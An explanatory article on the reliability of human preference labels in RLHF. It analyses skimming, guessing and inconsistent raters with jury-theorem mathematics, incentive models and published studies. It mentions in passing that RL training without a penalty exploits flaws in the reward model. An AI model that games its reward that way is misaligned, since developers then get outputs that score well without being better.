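# Reliability of human preference labels for AI training when raters skim or abstain

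## How preference labels are collected and what makes a majority informative

A preference label records which of two AI outputs a person judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in bulk and train on them, most often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give the labels, called raters, may be paid annotators or users of a product. Checking two long answers takes time, so some raters choose at a glance, go by what they already believe about the models, or skip the pair. Developers and researchers often take the majority of several raters' choices, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. How well this works depends on how many raters read both answers and what the others do instead.

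### The training pipeline

RLHF starts from a language model already trained on a large body of writing to predict text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, divide the work into three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes the model on demonstration answers written by people. Second, the model produces two responses to the same prompt, a rater picks one, and the developer trains a separate reward model to score the chosen response higher. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving the answers.

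Liu and colleagues illustrate the comparison step with a pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label contains only that choice, so it would have been the same whether the rater looked up the name, liked the longer answer or trusted anything that sounds like GPT-4.

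Labels enter the reward model through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the better-scored response 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Put another way, the log odds of the choice equal the difference between the scores. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable:

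$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the rater chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the one passed over. Nothing in the sum depends on who the rater was or how long they looked. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model, but it keeps the same assumed link between choices and score differences.

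Developers also use AI-generated preference labels. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. Human labels remain in use, though. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the work crowd workers do to improve its models, according to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy clauses.

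### How many raters judge each pair

Often only one person labels each comparison. HH and PRISM, two of the public datasets that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares, each have a single rater per prompt. HH, which came out of Anthropic's early work, has 169,352 comparisons, and PRISM has 27,172. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset with one labeller for most comparisons and several for a small subset. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) use MultiPref, which has four labels on every pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. For training, the researchers kept one of the four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", and they used the majority vote only for the evaluation labels.

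Collecting fewer labels per pair lets a fixed budget cover more prompts, since the money for five labels on one pair could instead pay for one label on each of five pairs. Anthropic's researchers took roughly this approach in 2022. They did little filtering of workers and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

Other collections do have overlapping raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, each with three to five independent raters. Raters score each pair from −3 to +3, with no zero. The researchers keep the three scores that agree most, drop the pair if those three differ by more than 2, and otherwise average them and round the result. Two scores of +1 and one of −1 average to a third, which rounds to a tie, and ties are excluded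 from reward-model training. If "differ" means the distance from lowest to highest score, a pair is used in that training only when the three retained raters agree on the winner. This is much stricter than a majority, although with five raters it can make a 3–2 split look unanimous by discarding the two dissenting scores.

*Cultivating Pluralism* introduces a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which account for a small part of the dataset. For images, *HPSv3* (2025) reports 9 to 19 raters per pair. Collecting many ratings of the same text is mostly a research practice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, has 25 ratings for each of 15 responses to 50 open-ended prompts. Such repeated ratings show how much raters differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studied pairs with several labels each and found that on about 39% of them, raters disagreed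 about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference.

It is harder to find out how companies collect their own preference labels. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the method used to collect it. The public datasets are the best available guide to what companies do, but they may not reflect it well.

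With one label per pair there is no vote on the pair. A majority still forms, inside the reward model. Suppose that $m$ raters label the same pair and $k$ of them choose output A. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is highest where $\sigma$ of the score gap equals $k/m$, so the fitted gap is $\log\frac{k}{m-k}$. It is positive if A has the majority, negative if B has it, and larger for a wider margin; four votes out of five give a gap of about 1.39. The same arithmetic applies to a thousand different pairs with one label each, so long as the reward model treats the pairs as alike. Say that in each of them one answer contains a subtle factual error and the other does not. If 600 of the thousand raters chose the accurate answer, the reward model comes to favour accuracy by a gap of about 0.41. If only 400 did, it comes to favour the error by the same amount. The electorate is then everyone who happened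 to meet a pair of that kind. (The correspondence is exact only in simple cases, and the fit can go wrong even where every pair's majority is right.)

### What a label can be right about

A majority of raters can be correct only if there is a correct answer, and many practitioners would deny that there is one. Lambert, in his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, says that preferences are "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the milder point that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because reasonable raters may disagree and a rater may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

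In the last example, a rater who rewards confidence on a wrong answer has made a mistake, and would presumably agree on finding out. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) accordingly defines the target of the label as a "deliberative reward", which is the evaluation that the developer wants the rater to apply after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion. The rater's deliberative preference is the choice that follows from that evaluation. A rater can have a deliberative preference even between the goldfish poems, although no fact about poetry settles which is better. Lambert's textbook lists a known bias in which the opening of a response has an outsized effect on the choice, and a rater who picked a poem on its first couplet might well have picked the other after reading both to the end. If so, the hasty label misreports what that rater prefers.

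Correctness in this sense is relative to the pair. A chosen answer can be false if the other one is worse.

What makes a label right also depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. Raters who serve as an extension of the designers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so a label is right if the designers would have made the same choice. OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Raters who serve as evidence report on something independent of the designers, such as a fact (is this answer true?) or the views of a community (would most people find this offensive?). Coyne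 places Anthropic's early work in this category because it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Raters who serve as an authority settle how the system should behave because they represent the public, much as a small legislature would.

The idea of a correct majority suits some of these roles better than others. It applies to extension and to evidence about facts, and for the latter Coyne thinks voting theory can justify reducing several judgements to one yes or no. For evidence about a community's views, he recommends keeping the percentages, since the aim is to estimate the spread of opinion. Under the authority model, the vote itself sets the standard, so there is no outside answer to compare it with. Careless reading still does damage there, because a representative who has not read the two outputs has hardly exercised judgement over them.

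*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection that deliberation does not fully answer. Survey research has long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and further reading cannot uncover a preference that a rater does not have. Careful, consistent raters may also interpret the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. According to the paper, combining labels recovers a signal when raters share an understanding of the criterion, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons with a clear difference in quality are thought to meet these conditions, but value-laden ones often do not. It is therefore safest to speak of "the better output" when the difference in quality is clear. Where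 careful raters would still split, a majority can at most estimate what most of them would choose after a full reading.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument for trusting a majority goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The entry *Jury Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a modern version. An odd number $n$ of people choose between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises. Under independence, whether one person is right has no bearing on the probability that another is. Under competence, each person is right with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half. The probability that the majority is right is then

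$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

and it rises with $n$ towards 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin with a bias towards the truth, and over many tosses the bias shows.

A careful reader is a rater who reads both outputs. Let $c$ be the share of raters who are careful readers, and suppose each careful reader picks the better output with probability $q = 0.9$, whichever output is better. If five raters all read carefully, then $c = 1$ and $p = q$. All five are right 59.0% of the time, exactly four are right 32.8% of the time, and exactly three are right 7.3% of the time, so the majority is right 99.1% of the time. With three careful readers, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time, and with seven, 99.7%. Much of the appeal of majority labels is that adding four labels to the first can reduce a 10% error rate to under 1%.

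If each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. For example, five raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time. If each rater is right exactly half the time, adding raters doesn't change the majority's accuracy.

Independence is the harder premise to satisfy. Raters' votes can be dependent even if they work alone and never see each other's choices. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who face the same evidence under the same conditions tend to be right together and wrong together, because the evidence is a common cause of their votes. Theorists usually respond by requiring independence only conditional on the state of the world, which here is whether A or B is better. Competence then has to hold in each state separately, and a rater who is right more than half the time on average may still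 fall short in one of them.

### Informative labels and correct majorities

A label is informative if its probability depends on which output is better. Some raters might choose A 95% of the time when A is better and 80% of the time when B is better, perhaps because A comes from the more famous model. Their labels are informative because a vote for B is four times as likely when B is better (20% against 5%). Yet the majority of five such raters is right 99.9% of the time when A is better and 5.8% of the time when B is. If the two cases are equally common, a single rater is right 57.5% of the time, which satisfies the competence premise in its original form. But most of the errors fall on pairs where B is better, and adding raters makes the majority less accurate on those pairs. With a thousand raters, A would get about 950 votes when A is better and about 800 when B is better. A wins either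 way, but someone who knew both rates could tell from the margin which output is better.

Xing models attention by writing the log odds of choosing A as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the deliberative difference in A's favour, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and $\eta$ is a tilt towards one output that has nothing to do with it. A label carries some information about quality if $\beta$ is above zero and the outputs differ, but none if $\beta$ is zero, however much the labels vary. For the majority to be right whichever output is better by a given amount, $\beta|\Delta|$ must exceed $|\eta|$. In the example with the famous model, $\beta|\Delta|$ is about 0.8 and $\eta$ is about 2.2, so the condition fails.

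A majority counts as correct here if it is more likely to be right than wrong, both when A is better and when B is better. If raters choose A 70% of the time when A is better and B 55% of the time when B is better, the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second. This meets the condition, although 59% is not reliable.

Whether the majority's accuracy climbs from there to near certainty depends on whether the raters' errors are independent. If they are independent given which output is better, accuracy in the weaker case rises from 59% with five raters to about 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001. Suppose instead that 80% of pairs are plain, with each rater right 90% of the time, and 20% contain a trap, such as a fluent falsehood, on which each rater is right only 10% of the time. Suppose also that traps are equally common whichever output is better.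 One rater is then right 74% of the time, and five independent raters with that accuracy would give a correct majority 89% of the time. In this example, however, the majority of five is right only 79.5% of the time, and adding raters cannot raise that above 80%, the share of pairs without a trap. The encyclopedia entry gives the general result that when some circumstances mislead everyone, a larger group becomes more reliable only up to a limit set by those circumstances.

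If a developer assumes that all five raters read carefully, make independent errors, and are each correct with probability $q = 0.9$, the majority label is correct with probability 99.1%. Suppose instead that each rater reads with probability $c = 0.2$, independently of the others. A group of five then has one careful reader on average, and about a third of groups have none.

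## Why raters skim and what shows that they do

Paid raters often lose money by reading closely, and volunteers gain little from it, so it is plausible that only one rater in five reads carefully. It is harder to establish how many skim in practice, because the labels do not show it.

### What reading costs the rater

Suppose it takes four minutes to read two long answers and check their claims, and 30 seconds to choose at a glance. For a rater who values an hour at $15, the extra 3.5 minutes are worth $0.875. Reading makes financial sense only if it brings in more than that, in pay or in continued work:

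$$\lambda\,(q-s)\,V \;>\; w\,(t_{\text{read}}-t_{\text{skim}})$$

On the left, $\lambda$ is the chance that the developer checks the label, and $V$ is what the rater loses if a checked label turns out wrong. The chance of a right label is $q$ after careful reading and $s$ after skimming. On the right, $w$ is the value of a minute, and the two $t$'s are the times that careful reading and skimming take.

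If the developer checks 5% of labels, a careful reader is right 90% of the time and a guesser is right 50% of the time, the left side is $0.02V$. Reading then pays only if a caught wrong label costs the rater more than $43.75, or almost three hours' earnings. A more accurate shortcut weakens the incentive to read. If the longer answer is better 70% of the time, a rater who always picks it has $s = 0.7$, and the threshold doubles to $87.50.

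Paying per pair also rewards skimming. At $1 a pair, a careful reader earns $15 an hour and a skimmer earns $120, for as long as the pairs last. Hourly pay removes that gain because the rater works the full hour either way, and the developer pays the extra $0.875 for each pair read carefully. But reading is still more tiring than clicking, and an hourly quota of pairs would bring back the time pressure.

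Users of a product who rate its answers usually earn nothing for it. A user may still want the majority to come out right, but one vote affects the majority only if the other votes are evenly split. If the other four raters of five are careful readers with $q = 0.9$, they split two against two only 4.9% of the time. The user also shares any improvement to the model with all its other users. But someone who asked a real question has to read an answer anyway, so the only extra work may be reading the second one.

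Shorter answers lower the cost of reading for every rater. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collectors of the original PRISM data told the models to keep answers under 50 words, partly to spare participants fatigue. If reading a pair takes one minute instead of four, the extra cost of reading falls from $0.875 to $0.125, and the loss needed to make reading worthwhile falls from $43.75 to $6.25.

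The inequality leaves out curiosity, pride in the work and a plain sense of obligation. It probably predicts more skimming than there is.

### Ways of skimming

In the simplest case, a rater who skims picks A or B at random. Random labels carry no information about quality, and one such rater's errors are independent of another's.

Other skimmers judge by a surface cue, such as length, bullet points, a confident tone or which side of the screen an answer is on. Their labels can be informative if the cue correlates with quality. But raters who rely on the same cue mislabel the same pairs, such as those where the longer answer is worse.

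A skimmer may also follow a prior belief that one model is better, and vote for whatever seems to come from it. In Xing's notation, all skimmers have an attention $\beta$ at or near zero, but they differ in the tilt $\eta$. The tilt is zero for a guesser, varies with the lengths of the answers for someone who goes by length, and always favours the same model for a believer. Researchers can make beliefs harder to act on by hiding the models' names. Kirk and colleagues also reassigned labels such as "Model A" in every trial, so that participants could not carry an opinion from one trial to the next. Raters may still recognise a model by its style.

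Asking raters how they chose does not settle whether they skimmed, because people can be unaware of what influenced them. When psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Some raters may have a chatbot choose the label. The label then depends on the chatbot's judgement, and raters who use the same chatbot share its errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a study of 165 crowdworkers in which the researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage chatbot use. This makes using a chatbot harder, but a determined rater can still retype the text or photograph the screen.

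### Swapped choices

People often fail to notice when someone replaces the option they chose with the one they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, the options were photographs of faces, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) made the same kind of swap with preference labels.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. All were fluent in English and had approval rates of at least 95% on earlier work. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH, Anthropic's public dataset. The answers were 50 to 500 characters long, a paragraph at most. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed a second page with a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of these pairs, the page showed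 the answer the participant had rejected. The page had no A or B label, and the participant could not look back at the other answer.

Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials, so 91.0% of swaps went undetected (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because that interval treats the trials as independent. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps, while about 34 would be expected if the trials were independent. In one trial, the participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed a rival answer that said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

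The swap happened after participants had chosen, so the experiment tested whether they remembered their choice and were willing to object. It does not show that 91% of the labels came from people who had not read the answers. People also miss swapped faces even though they looked at both.

The written reasons give more direct evidence of reading. Wu used language models to sort the reasons by which answer they matched, then checked the results by hand. In 34.5% of trials, the reason matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, although the page displayed the other one. One person wrote that the answer "went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true only of the original choice. These participants had evidently read at least part of that answer, and if they skimmed anything, it was the second page. Another 21.0% of reasons matched the substituted answer.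 The remaining 35.5% were generic, such as "Good response. I like it", and might have come from a skimmer or from a careful reader who was tired of writing reasons. Counting the 9.0% of trials in which participants caught the swap, 43.5% show some familiarity with the original answer, while the other 56.5% don't show whether the participant had read it.

Eleven participants objected at least once during the task. Nine more noticed the swap but said nothing until a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have cared too little about the difference between two similar answers to object, even if they had read both carefully.

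Agreement with existing labels is a better guide to how carefully the participants chose. They agreed with the HH labels 56.1% of the time, and two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Wu compares this with the roughly 63% agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and HH's raters. Suppose that careful readers among Wu's participants would also have matched the HH labels 63% of the time, and that everyone else guessed. Then

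$$0.561 = 0.63\,c + 0.50\,(1-c), \qquad c \approx 0.47$$

so a little under half the choices would have come from careful reading. This is a rough figure. Even if it rests on all 1,000 choices, sampling error allows a $c$ of anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.71. If the skimmers went by a cue that matched the HH labels 55% of the time, $c$ would be only 0.14. Wu's pairs may also have been closer calls than the ones Anthropic's researchers judged, in which case careful readers would have agreed less than 63% of the time and $c$ would be higher. (Wu's other experiments concern AI judges and reward models.)

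### Raters who contradict themselves

Another way to look for unreliable labels is to find raters who judge the same thing differently. Ghafouri and colleagues did this in two datasets. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 people gave 68,371 scores to model responses (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 according to how harmful a helpful answer would be. Alignment research uses both kinds of score, although neither is a choice between two outputs.

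Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similarly worded items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both percentages are hard to interpret. An appendix to the same paper gives 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, out of 43,933 pairs. This larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which a rater would have good reason to score differently. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of these the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for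 ways to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels and suppress the automatic shutdown.

To see what such raters do to a majority, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each person. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores}}$$

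A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. The researchers split the raters at the median. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority vote, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful".

According to the abstract, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority on 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. The detailed results point to smaller effects. Drawing ratings only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the majority on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of both changes, but a developer who filtered out the inconsistent half would see only the 11.3%. Similarly, the abstract's 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, which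 is 13.19 points. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap.

An 11% change in the majority labels is still large, but the filtered labels may not be better. Li and colleagues wrote requests to vary in harmfulness, so a careful reader should give different scores to different requests about self-harm. A skimmer who reacts to the word "self-harm" would score them all high and be counted as consistent. The consistent half of raters did rate requests as more harmful, and raters' inconsistency ratios had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm ratings. Skimming for alarming words would produce this pattern, but so would careful reading by people with strict moral views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure produces a better reward model.

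### Carelessness or no settled view

Ghafouri and colleagues think that many contradictory ratings come from people who had no opinion to report. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated on several issues.

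Whether a rater skimmed or had no view matters for the cost inequality. Enough pay for careful reading can get a skimmer to read, but it can't make the label more informative when the rater has no view, because $q$ is then no higher than $s$.

The researchers tested their explanation on 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning views formed on the spot from whatever stood out. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

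Some cases favour one explanation. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100. The reply takes a second to read, so failure to read it can hardly be the reason, though careless use of the slider might be. In another case, a model repeated the user's question, and one person scored this 47 and 1. It's hard to see how anyone who had looked at the reply could give it a 47. But many cases, such as an accurate account of the rules of geocaching that one person scored 89 and 15, fit either explanation.

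The 25-to-4 split is weak evidence of how common inattention is, because the researchers relied heavily on whether a stable preference about the content was plausible. Careless ratings of greetings and plain facts would mostly be classified as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe what raters were thinking. Some of the repeats may also not be separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two new responses from the same model, and a model sometimes produces the same short reply twice, so some raters may have seen two identical replies at once.

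Ghafouri and colleagues answer the suggestion that their raters were simply inattentive by pointing out that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and handled clear cases well. Li and colleagues had included three items that told participants to give a score within a stated range, and they excluded the 8 people out of 108 who failed any of them. The other 100 gave average scores of 92.0 to three plainly harmful requests and 6.6 to three plainly harmless ones, a gap that a group clicking at random could not produce.

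Raters could still have been skimming for surface cues. One of the harmful requests mentioned a car bomb and one of the harmless ones mentioned a resume, and a glance is enough to tell those apart. A glance would not be enough to tell apart two descriptions of reactor sabotage in different technical language. A direct test would be to give some raters more money or time for reading and see whether they contradict themselves less. This should make skimmers more consistent but should not help people who have no view.

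The inconsistency ratio also varied smoothly from rater to rater, with no clear division between good and bad raters, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores were at least partly related to the subject. Many raters probably read some items carefully and rush others. If so, $c$ is better understood as the share of judgements made with careful reading than as the share of conscientious raters.

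### Time spent and work checked

Measured times suggest that crowdworkers don't rush through everything. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelled 20 quotations and answered two comprehension questions. The recommended time was 20 to 30 minutes, but they took 35 on average, or about a minute and a half per item. PluriHarms participants, who earned $15 an hour, took a median of 65 minutes over 60 survey questions and 150 short requests. This leaves at most 25 seconds per request, which is enough time to read it.

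*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that crowdworkers who marked passages within texts spent an average of 129.1 seconds on each text, at a cost to the researchers of about $0.50 per text. If all of that went to the worker, the pay was about $14 an hour, and somebody who finished each text in 30 seconds would have made $60 an hour. Evidently many workers did not rush despite this incentive. But the average would also be 129 seconds if half the workers took four minutes and the other half took 18 seconds. Marking passages is also harder to fake than choosing between A and B, so these times may overstate the care that people take over preference labels.

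In the *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* experiment, each crowdworker redid a text-labelling task from published research. On the less reliable tasks, both human coders and language models agreed less with the human coders' labels. Crowdworkers' agreement with the coders was lower throughout. The difficulty of the texts does not seem to fully explain this, because crowdworkers did not catch up on the more reliable tasks. Haste or lack of training could also have contributed.

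However, they were not all guessing. The researchers measured disagreement by Gini impurity, the chance that two randomly drawn labels for the same text differ. It was 10 percentage points higher on texts that had divided the human coders than on texts where the coders were unanimous. Random labels would have been equally mixed on both groups of texts.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports the bleakest figure, a kappa of 0.07 for agreement among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Experts reached 0.85, though only after discussing their differences. If the task was a choice between two equally common labels, and workers either read carefully and chose correctly with probability $q = 0.9$ or guessed, kappa would equal $0.64c^2$, where $c$ is the share of labels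 given after careful reading. A kappa of 0.07 then gives a $c$ of about 0.33.

Estimates of the careless share therefore range from 7% in PluriHarms, based on failed attention checks, to about half in Wu's experiment and two thirds on Mechanical Turk. Much of the spread comes from how carelessness was measured. An attention check catches only people who miss an explicit instruction, while estimates based on low agreement also count some careful people as careless because they were untrained or honestly disagreed. The higher estimates also depend on skimmers guessing at random. If skimmers instead follow a shared cue, they agree with one another more often than guessers would, and the same kappa of 0.07 would imply even fewer careful readers.

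## Majority votes when skimmers guess at random

A skimmer who guesses at random favours neither output, and one skimmer's guess has nothing to do with another's. Guessers add noise to a vote but don't tilt it. If a rater reads carefully with probability $c$ and otherwise guesses, the chance of a right label is

$$p = cq + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac12 + c\left(q-\frac12\right)$$

The second form is easier to interpret. A careful reader is more accurate than chance by $q-\frac12$, and skimming multiplies that advantage by $c$. With $c = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, the advantage shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8, so a single label is right 58% of the time.

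*ROPO* (2024) derives the same dilution for direct preference optimisation when random errors flip some of the training labels. A guess is equivalent to a careful label with a 50% chance of being flipped. If one rater in five is careful and the rest guess, the mix of right and wrong labels is therefore the same as if all five were careful and 40% of their labels were flipped.

$p$ stays above one half, however small $c$ is, as long as some raters read and those who do are right more often than chance. $p$ is also the same whichever output is better. If the raters' errors are independent, Condorcet's theorem therefore applies, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. One careful reader in a hundred would be enough in principle, but a developer would then need about 42,000 raters per pair to be 95% sure that the majority is right.

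### The price in extra labels

Realistic groups are much smaller, and guessing makes their majority votes far less accurate. With $c = 0.2$, a majority of five is right 64.7% of the time, compared with 99.1% if all five read carefully. In the table, $q$ stays at 0.9 and the share of careful readers varies.

| Careful share $c$ | One label right | Majority of five right | Raters needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
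| 1 | 90% | 99.1% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 83.7% | 15 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 64.7% | about 105 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 57.5% | about 420 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 53.7% | about 1,700 |

The majority of three careful readers is right 97.2% of the time, more often than the majority of 105 raters when about 21 read carefully and the rest guess at random. At $1 a label, the developer would pay $3 for the three careful readers and $105 for the larger group.

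21 careful readers do worse than three because skimmers' random votes sometimes cancel out the readers' lead. In a group of 100 raters, 20 of whom read, an average of 18 readers choose the better output and two choose the worse one, giving the better output a lead of 16 votes. The other 80 raters split evenly on average, but in any one vote they typically favor one output by about nine votes. Occasionally, they favor the worse output by enough to cancel the readers' 16-vote lead.

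The readers' lead grows in proportion to the number of raters, while the guessers' typical lead grows only with its square root. If $c$ halves, the group must be four times as large to restore the balance. For small $c$, the number of raters needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{4c^2\left(q-\frac12\right)^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a 95% chance of a right majority and 2.326 for 99%. With $q = 0.9$, these come to about $4.2/c^2$ and $8.5/c^2$. Going from 95% to 99% therefore doubles the number of raters, whereas halving the share who read quadruples it.

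Much the same rule holds when a model learns from many labelled examples without a majority vote. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that preference training can tolerate a share of randomly flipped labels up to one half minus a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Guessing makes the share of wrong labels one half minus $c(q-\frac12)$, so $N/\log N$ must grow as $1/c^2$ to stay within the limit. The proof assumes that the examples fall into two well-separated clusters and that training stops early, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number of labels needed. Im and Li also cite concerns that over 25% of the labels in HH are noise. If guessing caused all of that noise and careful readers had $q = 0.9$, fewer than 63% of the labels would have come from careful reading.

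A plain majority vote wastes labels because it gives a guess as much weight as a careful judgement. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) analyses a crowd of "hammers", who are always right, and "spammers", who guess. If each worker labels a batch of items, an algorithm can estimate who is reliable from how well their answers agree with other workers' answers. The number of labels needed per item then grows as $1/c$ instead of $1/c^2$, a saving of very roughly a factor of five at $c = 0.2$. The paper also proves that no method can improve on that rate for every kind of crowd, unless the developer can track good workers and rehire them.

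These figures assume that $c$ is the same for every pair. Suppose instead that 40% of raters read when the answers are short and nobody reads when they are long, and that half the pairs are long. The average $c$ is still 0.2, and a majority of five does about as well as before, at 64.0%. But adding raters now helps only with the short pairs. On the long ones, the majority is right half the time however many raters vote, so overall accuracy can never exceed 75%. A developer who measures only the average $c$ would wrongly expect extra labels to raise accuracy beyond that limit.

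### Why larger groups may read less

The table also treats $c$ as independent of the number of raters. That may be wrong if raters read because they want the majority to come out right. A vote is pivotal, or decisive, only when the others tie. If $2n$ other people vote at random, the chance of an exact tie is

$$\binom{2n}{n}\frac{1}{4^n} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

The chance of a tie is about 8% among 100 other raters and 2.5% among 1,000. Ties are rarer when some of the others read, because raters who read tend to vote for the better output. With $c = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, the chance falls to 2.2% among 100 others and to about one in 17 million among 1,000. Each rater can then save the effort of reading and rely on everyone else's, which economists call free riding.

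Suppose that a right majority is worth $50 to each rater, and that careful reading costs an extra $0.875 of time, as in the earlier example. Reading raises the chance that the rater's own vote is right from 50% to 90%. It is worth the time only if

$$P(\text{tie}) \times 0.4 \times \$50 > \$0.875$$

or in other words if the chance of a tie is above 4.375%. In a small group everyone reads. In a larger one, reading by everybody would make ties too rare to justify it, so some raters stop. Their guesses make ties more likely again, until reading and guessing are equally attractive. The next table gives the resulting share of readers, if all raters face the same choice and are equally likely to read.

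| Raters | Share who read | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 87% | 98.7% |
| 25 | 40% | 95.2% |
| 101 | 14% | 86.5% |
| 301 | 2% | 62.5% |
| 335 or more | 0% | 50% |

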